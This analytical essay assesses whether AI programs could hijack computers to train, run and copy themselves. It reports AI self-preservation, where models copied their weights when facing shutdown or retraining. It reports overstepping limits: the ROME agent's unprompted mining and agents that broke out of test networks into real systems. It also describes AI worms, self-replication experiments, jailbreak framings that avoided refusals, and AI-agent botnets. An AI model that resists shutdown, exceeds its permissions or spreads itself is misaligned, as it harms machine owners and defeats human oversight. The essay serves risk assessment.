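In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Until recently, outsiders had generally assumed that leading models needed more than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and that in many cases the models used considerably less.

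backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters, because an unmonitored smaller cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. He thinks some of them probably did.

A model that needed only 10^25 operations would take the 10,000 hijacked A100s about four months with full control, or more than 13 months at 30%. That is still a very long time to go unnoticed, but much less implausible than 11 years.

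A hijacker who knew only published training methods would probably need more computation than Anthropic to train an equally good model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of AI's recent improvement to better algorithms and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). But he also expects AI to do more of the research into algorithms, which could reduce the computation needed.

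Memory is another obstacle. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores extra numbers for adjusting each one. Training the 27-billion-parameter model this way would take 432 gigabytes, more than five 80-gigabyte A100s can hold. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes could train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters.

The hijacker's 10,000 A100s would also be in hundreds of different places. In ordinary training, the machines exchange their adjustments to the model after every step. For the 27-billion-parameter model, each exchange is about 54 gigabytes, which takes seven minutes at one gigabit per second. A run with 100,000 steps would spend 16 months on these exchanges alone. Training on a single cluster would avoid these slow exchanges, but a cluster with 400 A100s would need 85 years to reach 10^26 operations.

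Adjusting an existing model is far easier. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, which one server with eight A100s could finish in two and a half days. An AI population on hijacked machines could therefore adapt an open-weight model to its needs, even if it could never train a leading model from scratch.

### What volunteers have achieved

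Volunteer computing networks show how much scattered machines can do when their owners cooperate. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, grew from about 30,000 devices to more than a million in early 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus. In April 2020 it announced a speed of 2.4 exaflop/s. Its researchers later published a more cautious peak of 1.01 exaflop/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores.

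The volunteers' machines were equal to about 1,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision that AI models use, and about 15,000 at the 32-bit precision common in protein simulations, where an H100 is much slower. The lower figure is probably the better guide for AI, since most home graphics cards in 2020 were not much faster at 16-bit work than at 32-bit. This was one of the largest volunteer efforts in the history of computing, and it supplied roughly as much computation as the middle estimate for hijacked machines today.

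Folding@home's work was also easy to divide. Each computer worked on its own piece of a simulation for hours before sending back the result, so a slow connection or a switched-off computer did little harm.

Running a large model across computers in many homes is harder but possible. Petals, a volunteer system from 2022, split the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM among scattered consumer GPUs and produced about one token per second. That is fast enough for a patient person but slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens to finish a task. It is much faster than the hypothetical chain of cameras because each graphics card can hold a much larger part of the model.

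Researchers have also found ways to train models over ordinary internet connections. Each group of machines trains separately for many steps, then compresses its adjustments to the model and exchanges them with the other groups. The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that it finished in late 2024 using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The method cut traffic between sites about 400-fold.

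A later and larger run, Covenant-72B from early 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Contributors could join or leave without permission. By the formula for training, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only half a percent of 10^26. The hijacker's 10,000 A100s could do the same computation in about six days if the network did not slow them down.

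These projects have largely solved the problem of slow connections between data centres, and Covenant-72B also coped with participants joining and leaving during training. But the participants used powerful data-centre GPUs, so the runs provide little evidence about what home computers could do. The participants also wanted the training to succeed, whereas the owner of a hijacked cluster will try to stop it.

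Scattered machines are better suited to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, and the machines doing it don't have to communicate with one another. Prime Intellect used outside contributors' GPUs to generate the attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025, while a central group of machines adjusted the parameters. Hijacked GPUs could generate attempts for an AI population, with one well-connected server adjusting the parameters. If a machine dropped out, the population would lose only that machine's unfinished attempts.

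## AI programs that spread or mine on machines they were not given

Hijackable GPUs might run a few thousand copies of a medium-sized model, but only if a program can break into those machines and set itself up there. Palisade Research's paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes this ability from inclination, meaning whether a model tries to copy itself. A program that a criminal orders to spread needs only the ability, but a rogue AI population that started without such orders would need both.

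Laboratory evidence that AI programs can spread or mine on machines they were not given is now strong, but evidence that they are inclined to do so is much patchier. In the known criminal botnets that use AI agents, people were giving the orders.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

An ordinary worm such as Mirai carries a fixed list of ways into a machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that instead uses a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack on it. The model, an open-weight one from 2025, fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100 GPU. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, set up to resemble a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days.

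On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper's figure for machines taken over is 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is apparently the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.) The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most.

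The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but got full control in only 44%, mostly because the model wrote faulty code for a sensible attack. It made up for these failures by trying again from another copy. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. The real gain was probably smaller, because some machines were harder to take over than others.

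The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The researchers supplied published instructions for three such flaws from April and May 2026, and the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Unlike Hajime, a worm that can read security advisories would not need its author to program each new way in.

Of the 33 machines, 28 had no GPU. Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that a copy on a weak machine sends its prompts to a copy on a hijacked GPU machine, which runs the model for both. If the GPU machine becomes unavailable, the copy on the weak machine switches to another. A hijacked device too weak to run a model, such as a camera, could therefore still be useful to an AI program.

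The main runs did not really test this arrangement, however. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy used a shared pool of GPUs they provided. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed a working model in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part has worked separately, but nobody has shown a worm running for a week entirely on GPUs it captured itself, so Guan and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they call the process self-sustaining.

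The worm spread slowly because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. It needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. A population of copies should grow faster and faster while targets are plentiful, but the network had only 33 machines and targets soon ran short, so growth was roughly steady at first and then slowed. Guan and colleagues think the slow pace gives defenders more time to respond, but they expect faster hardware and better models to shorten that time.

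### Breaking in and installing a copy

Unlike in the case of the shared GPUs, a model in Palisade's experiment had to break into a test server through a flaw in a web application, then install an open-weight model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of Claude and GPT private, so those models installed a copy of Qwen instead. The Claude and GPT results show how well those models can install a model, but they are not examples of self-replication.

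| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
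| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The samples are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5.4's 12 successes in 36 runs, for example, are consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 50%. But the rise in success rate from Opus 4 (released in May 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is far too large to be chance.

That rise came almost entirely from better system administration, not better hacking. The hard part was moving a very large file and getting the model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but finished only two copies. GPT-5 took control in 45 of the 47 runs it did not refuse and finished none. Opus 4.6 did no better at breaking in, but it finished 29 copies. AI companies are likely to keep improving their models at system administration, because customers want it for legitimate work.

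Refusals depended heavily on details of the request. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against the first test server, none against the second and 78% against the third. Palisade's researchers attribute some of the later refusals to the server's name, which appeared in the instructions. They could often avoid a refusal by describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety test. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse, so refusals offer little protection against someone determined to release a worm.

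In one test, Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies of itself in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one set of instructions on a server in Canada, and the copies spread from there to the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each server through a different flaw. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

Most chains would end sooner. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before the machine's owner or a rival removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines. Each attempt takes about an hour, so a copy that survived for a day would have enough time if it could find them. Griffioen found that each device infected with Mirai infected fewer than one other on average, even though Mirai's targets were far more common than GPU servers.

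### What the laboratory tests made easier

Both experiments made spreading much easier than it would be on the real internet. Every machine on Guan and colleagues' network had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from all the others, and none had software to detect an intruder. Palisade's servers each had a single simple flaw that led to a login for the whole machine, which Palisade's researchers accept is rare in practice. They also told the model which server to attack and made sure the server had a suitable GPU. Both teams instructed the model to spread.

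Guan and colleagues also had to help the worm copy itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it installed its own software. They wrote tools that did most of the installation, and with those tools, 88% of takeovers led to a running copy. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that outside experts disagreed about how alarming the worm is.

Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a small model could work out how to break into varied machines, not whether it could find rare targets or hide from defenders. They planted the kinds of weaknesses that attackers commonly use against real companies. They also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect. Palisade's researchers say that AI hacking is improving anyway and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. They did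 not tune the models or the agent software for the task, so their results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

These are good evidence that the ability exists, but they don't show how fast such a program would spread in practice, which depends on how many suitable machines are open and how soon their owners respond. Exposed Ray clusters are worrying because a program could enter one easily, though there are probably only a few thousand of them.

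### Do models try to copy themselves unasked?

A test that orders a model to spread can't show whether it would do so without the order. Other experiments give the model a reason to copy itself without telling it to. Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

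*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites several similar results. In one study, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when running a group of cloud machines under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It tried to copy its parameters elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials when given the opportunity, compared with 0.5% without that training.

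The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though the ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Whether models make such attempts therefore seems to depend mostly on the situation. This is only partly reassuring, since people now run AI agents in far more kinds of situations than any laboratory can test. Palisade's researchers also expect training on long tasks to favour models that avoid being shut down, because a model can't finish its task once it has been shut down. The tests so far neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out.

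### The ROME incident

The best-known case of an AI agent misusing computers without being told to involves ROME. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training this agent to write software and carry out other long tasks. The team's technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised severe alerts because the training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

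The team first suspected an intruder or a wrong setting, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team checked the times against its own records, it found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one episode, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall. According to the paper, the agent had not been instructed to do any of this. The story became widely known in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

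The paper covers the incident in a few paragraphs and leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. It doesn't say how many GPUs did the mining, for how long, or in how many episodes. It also doesn't identify the currency, the tasks involved, or who owned the outside address and the wallet that would have received the coins. It includes none of the logs.

It is also unclear which model was responsible. The account begins with the team using several different models to generate recorded runs for training data, but then attributes the behaviour to ROME's reinforcement learning. The team built many of its tasks from public code, so an agent might also have run a miner hidden in someone else's software. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

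The evidence that mining took place is fairly good, because the alerts came from a firewall the agent did not control, but the evidence about why the agent mined is weak. The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests they helped the agent towards some goal. However, the team also says the tasks did not require them, and it doesn't show that mining ever improved the agent's score.

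ROME misused machines that its developers had provided for training. It did not break into anyone else's GPUs to mine, and nothing in the paper suggests that it copied itself.

### Models that left their test environments

AI agents got into other people's computers in the summer of 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the disclosures of the companies involved. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models found a way out of the test network and onto the internet, then broke into systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead of solving the test problems as intended. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, and no person directed the individual steps.

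On the way, the agent took control of a workspace that someone was renting from a cloud company and used it as a base. This is one of the clearest public examples of an AI program using a machine it had not been given. But the agent was still working on its assigned test, and it did not copy itself.

The incident prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own hacking tests. It found six runs in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions said they were not. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of the older models kept attacking after finding evidence that its target was real, whereas Anthropic's latest model stopped at that point. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt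 by a model to escape or copy itself.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how often models would do the same elsewhere, since most tests probably gave them no chance to. Matsuoka concludes that telling an agent where it may go does not work as a barrier. These cases fall between directed spread and spread on a program's own initiative, because people chose the goal but not the victims. An agent could take over computers this way because they were useful for its task, without any inclination to survive or multiply.

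### CARBONATO and other campaigns with human operators

Criminals have begun to put AI agents on hijacked machines. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown found a botnet's files on its operators' own server, which had been open to the internet without a password since May. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes the botnet, which spreads through other people's open machines.

CARBONATO gets in through open Docker services, as many cryptocurrency miners do. On each machine it installs Hermes Agent, a free AI agent program, and replaces only the file that describes the agent's role. The new 39-line file contains instructions to carry out orders sent through the messaging service Telegram, keep access to the machine, and collect passwords and keys, prioritizing keys for AI models.

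In the Carbonato botnet, an operator types a task into Telegram, a model running elsewhere turns it into commands, and the Hermes agent runs them on the hijacked machine. The infected machine therefore doesn't need a GPU or enough memory for a model. According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), the malware searches neighbouring networks for new victims every five minutes, and clues in the files suggest that the operators are in Costa Rica.

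Ordinary scripts spread CARBONATO, not its AI agent, as 林 (2026) reports in *Carbonato 殭屍網路部署 AI 代理 滲透遭駭 Docker 主機*, so the botnet could grow just as well without a model. It is closer to an older kind of botnet with a more convenient control panel than to Guan and colleagues' worm. Its search for AI keys may matter more in the long run, since stolen keys could cover the cost of the model that gives the agent its commands.

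Other campaigns in 2026 also had a person in charge. In July a Russian hacker built a small botnet with Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers, after telling it that he was an authorised security tester (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*). In November an unskilled attacker targeted more than 50 organisations, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, using a Hermes agent whose refusals had been removed. The agent supplied nearly all the skill, but it needed constant direction. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* reports that he typed 1,801 orders in nine days.

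Some attackers give the agent more freedom. The Hacker News describes a campaign in which an agent listed targets, found attack tools and launched attacks without further human help. Palo Alto Networks linked the campaign to a hacker in China. A person had still set the agent up for that purpose, and the article doesn't mention the agent copying itself.

As of early December 2026, no AI program is publicly known to have spread by its own decisions from one hijacked machine to another outside a laboratory. In October, Anthropic researchers warned that small models could be capable of spreading across vulnerable smart devices within months, according to *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026). Most hijacked cameras and routers can't hold a model, so such a worm would have to either run on better-equipped devices or use cameras and routers only to reach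 other machines and run its model elsewhere.

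## How far open computers resemble surplus resources in ecology

A self-replicating AI would arrive on an internet already full of miners and botnets. Ecologists study a similar problem when they ask why new plants overrun some plant communities and fail in others. They call a community's susceptibility to newcomers its invasibility, and one theory attributes it to resources that the resident plants leave unused.

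People have compared software to pests before. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) warned that nuisance programs could slowly degrade the web without destroying the world. The theory of unused resources is more useful than these comparisons because it makes predictions that can be tested against the record of hijacked computers.

### Supply minus use

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*, argue that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused light, water or nutrients rises. This happens when supply grows faster than the resident plants can use it, as in a very wet year, or when they use less, as after heavy grazing or disease. A meadow that is very hard to invade one summer can therefore be easy to invade the next. The newcomers' seeds also have to arrive while the resources are unused.

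In one experiment, researchers sowed a Derbyshire grassland in 1990 with 54 species that did not already grow there, varying the amount of fertiliser and disturbance. Five years later, both had clearly helped the sown species, and their effects compounded when combined.

A similar balance for computers gives the daily change in free capacity:

ΔA = (D + V + G + L) − (C + O)

A is the capacity that an outsider could take over and that no intruder currently holds. It grows by D when new devices come online with weak settings, by V when new flaws are discovered, by G when owners abandon servers, and by L when intruders lose capacity, through a restart or a takedown, on machines that stay open. It shrinks by C when owners close off free capacity, mostly by patching, and by O when intruders occupy more of it.

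When the Hajime worm's author added an exploit for MikroTik routers in March 2018, about 50,000 devices were open to Hajime. The worm infected them in roughly a day and then stopped growing.

The balance leaves out most idle computers. Unlike unused light, which any seedling can take, an idle server with a strong password and current patches is available only to its owner. The idle cloud capacity that Cast AI measured is therefore mostly irrelevant. A busy machine can also be worth taking, because an intruder can shut down the owner's programs, as some of the scripts on hijacked Ray clusters did.

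Davis and colleagues were unsure how far their theory applied to animals, since an aggressive animal may not need unused resources to move in. Malware that evicts its rivals is like such an animal, because it can take over a computer that other malware is already using.

### Bursts, rivals and saturation

The theory predicts that invasions will come in bursts, soon after the supply of resources jumps or the resident species suffer damage. Hijackings follow this pattern. Miners reached servers with the React2Shell flaw within about two days of its disclosure. If owners secured half the remaining vulnerable servers every ten days, an intruder who arrived a month late would have found only an eighth of them still open.

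Takedowns resemble damage to resident species, because they remove the occupant and leave the machine open. After Rapper Bot was taken down, its rivals divided up its devices. A botnet can also regain the machines it loses. eSecurity Planet's *2M Devices at Risk as Kimwolf Botnet Abuses Proxy Networks* reports that Kimwolf grew back from almost nothing to millions of infections, even though the proxy company IPIDEA said it had closed the route Kimwolf was using.

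Another prediction is that a community will be easier to invade the longer its residents take to use up a new supply. Owners are slow to secure their machines, and some stay open for years. But other intruders are fast, and Unit 42's remote-login decoys lasted only about three hours on average before the first break-in. The right seed may take years to reach a meadow, whereas intruders scan the internet constantly, so a popular kind of open machine is rarely unoccupied for long. Counts of open machines therefore overstate how many an AI program could take without competing against other intruders.

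Davis and colleagues argue that a newcomer much like the residents can get in and stay if resources keep fluctuating. Some older theories held instead that an invader must have some advantage the residents lack. The Mirai variants fit the fluctuating-resources argument well, since they all came from the same code and kept replacing one another on the same devices.

However, one botnet sometimes displaces most of the others. According to Krebs on Security, Aisuru had outcompeted nearly every other device botnet by October 2025. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes a botnet of Android TV devices that aggressively removes competing malware and calls the rivalry "a resource war over available IoT bandwidth".

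A botnet's growth also levels off when open machines run out, as Mirai's did in September 2016, and resumes when an operator finds a new supply. A source quoted by CyberScoop called the TV boxes that Kimwolf reached behind home routers "an untapped population of bots". Closing off one supply does not necessarily shrink a botnet that has already used it. After Totolink secured the update server that had allegedly spread Aisuru, QiAnXin XLab still put the botnet at around 300,000 devices.

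Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers competing with a rogue AI for computing power as a defence. Governments facing a catastrophic rogue AI could release "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste the processing power there. These programs would need to break into machines and adapt quickly enough to compete. Ideally they would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer considers AI tools of this kind highly speculative, but more promising than nuclear electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet.

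In the balance, vermin would raise O and patching raises C. Both leave less for the rogue AI, but patching also leaves the owner with a working computer. Hajime is a mild precedent, since it occupied devices and blocked the entry points that Mirai used.

The comparison is weaker when many computers run the same software. Davis and colleagues expect no necessary link between the number of species in a community and how easily newcomers invade it. *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader*, a later experiment with 315 artificial communities, found that fluctuating nutrients had a weaker effect on invasion where there were more species. Variety probably matters more among computers, because machines that run the same software share its flaws and one exploit can open all of them. This is more like a disease spreading through a field planted with a single crop than a weed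 growing on spare nitrogen.

### What has no counterpart in a meadow

A single company can close a whole class of machines, as Deutsche Telekom did with its customers' routers. Google's action against IPIDEA in January 2026 cut the number of devices available to proxy operators by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). By contrast, nobody can quickly remove the surplus nitrogen from every field in a country, though a farmer can plough up a single field.

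Stolen cloud accounts don't fit the balance, because the intruders order new machines instead of looking for idle ones. The account's quota limits how many they can order, and patching servers doesn't change that quota.

Most of today's intruders also depend on buyers. A plant uses light and water directly, whereas mined coins have to be sold and a proxy botnet needs customers. Krebs on Security reports that AI companies' demand for data is helping to support a glut of proxies. If that demand disappeared, many TV boxes would no longer be worth hijacking, although they would be just as open. An AI program would be more like a plant, because it would use the computation directly.

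The machines also differ enormously in value. Davis and colleagues can subtract use from supply because they measure both in the same unit, but hijackers have no common unit. Kimwolf's boxes are a huge resource for a proxy seller and almost useless to an AI program, so A must be calculated separately for each use.

Davis and colleagues expected no general relationship between a community's productivity and how easily newcomers invade it. Among computers, the more valuable machines seem harder to take over, since owners tend to fix those first. The exposed Ray clusters are the main exception. For AI, the result would depend mostly on a few owners of large clusters.

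Even where the theory works, it doesn't predict which newcomers will move in. Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018) found in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility* that it explained how open plant communities were to invasion, but not why exotic species gained more than native ones. That depended partly on which species were nearby. Today, the intruders most likely to reach an open server are criminals with mining scripts, and an AI program would have to get there before them or remove them.

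### The Rogue Replication scenario

The best-known attempt to quantify a rogue AI population is *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It branches off from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress told as a story. In its scenario, developers release an open-weight model in mid-2026 that can copy itself across the cloud. Some people run the model carelessly, while others release copies deliberately, often giving them cryptocurrency to start with.

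| Date in the scenario | Rogue AIs running |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | about 100,000 |
| Early 2027 | about 1 million |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million |

In the scenario, 70% of the rogue AIs in November are trying to earn money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to do harm. Money-makers are the largest group because they start with more resources and spend most of their income on computing power to run more copies of themselves. Many still send money to whoever released them. The scenario counts them as rogue because nobody can control them, but a stricter definition would exclude some of the others, such as those following a state's orders.

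As of early December 2026, no rogue AI population close to 100,000 is publicly known. That counts against the scenario's dates, and less strongly against its mechanism. A small population that rented its computers could go unnoticed, because there would be no owners of hijacked machines to complain, but 100,000 programs, many using illegal methods, would be much harder to miss.

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, growth slows in 2027 as the population approaches what the scenario calls saturation, when bottlenecks make further increases difficult. One commenter thought the scenario underestimated how much the programs could gain by persuading people to work for them. The author replied that the models would be too large for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most". Another commenter suggested that the leading AI company could use its own model to test new public ones and,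 if one proved dangerous, push for laws against open models and perhaps for confiscating computing power.

The limits also depend on where the computers come from. If each instance does one task at a time with a 27-billion-parameter model, and one A100 can serve ten instances, the roughly 3,000 hijacked A100s usable at any moment would support 30,000 instances. That is less than a third of the scenario's figure for November 2026. At that rate, a million instances would need 100,000 A100s. This is only about 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it is far more than hijackers could plausibly find, so a population of that size would have to get most of its computers some other way. In the scenario, many of the programs rent them.

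### Stealing computers or renting them

At two dollars an hour for an A100, each of those instances would cost 20 cents an hour, or $4.80 a day. A program that could do paid work, or commit fraud, might easily earn that. Mining on hijacked servers would be a poor way to earn it, because covering the cost of each instance would take about 18 servers. A larger model would cost more, perhaps many times more.

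A program that kept a hijacked A100 GPU for ten days would save $480 in rent. In Palisade's experiment, breaking into each new machine and starting a copy took about an hour. Even if only one attempt in three succeeded, stealing would be worth the effort as long as the program could find open GPU machines. A program that only minimized cost would therefore probably steal what GPUs it could and rent the rest.

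People who doubt that renting would work argue that it is easier to control who buys computing power than to prevent crime. Five large cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips, and they could require proof of identity from anyone who rents the chips. An AI population would also be easier to detect if it rented more machines.

The opposing argument is that GPUs are spread worldwide, some sellers ask for hardly any identification, and a program could pay people to rent machines for it. On this view, a few countries with lax rules would be enough. The argument is fairly convincing for a small population of rogue programs, and its supporters don't generally claim that such programs could get a large share of the world's GPUs.

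Sellers may not want to help either. In the scenario, a cloud company notices accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads. The authorities would probably confiscate the computers without compensation if the company reported the accounts, so someone there copies the model and sells access to it. Governments later require strict identity checks, but many of the programs get around them by hacking, paying people or stealing identities.

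A program could also combine theft and renting. In the short story *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* (geohot, 2026), a small model on an office worker's laptop uses the worker's identity to get into the employer's network, finds accounts there for renting cloud machines, and starts a larger model on one at the employer's expense. In a real case, the React2Keys attacker used stolen cloud accounts to look for more victims. The cloud company sees a paying customer in such cases, and the theft shows up only on the victim's bill.

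Real incidents so far provide little evidence about which route an AI program would choose. The ROME agent, whose mining Fortune (2026) presented as part of a pattern of rogue behaviour, was already running on the servers it misused, and there is no sign that it spent money on more.

Several findings would make stealing look more likely to support a large population:

- a careful count that found hundreds of thousands of GPUs in clusters open to strangers
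- intruders who kept hijacked GPUs for weeks and ran AI models on them instead of miners
- a laboratory worm that survived for a week using only GPUs it had captured itself.

Renting would look more likely if AI agents regularly earned more than their computing costs without a person finding the work or handling the money. It would also help to know whether cloud companies were finding accounts with no human customer behind them. If a rogue population ever appeared, strict identity checks on cloud customers would be a good test of whether most of its machines were rented or hijacked. A population running mostly on rented machines should shrink soon after the checks began, unless it switched to stolen accounts. The checks would have little effect if most of the machines were hijacked, since the population would then shrink only as owners secured them.
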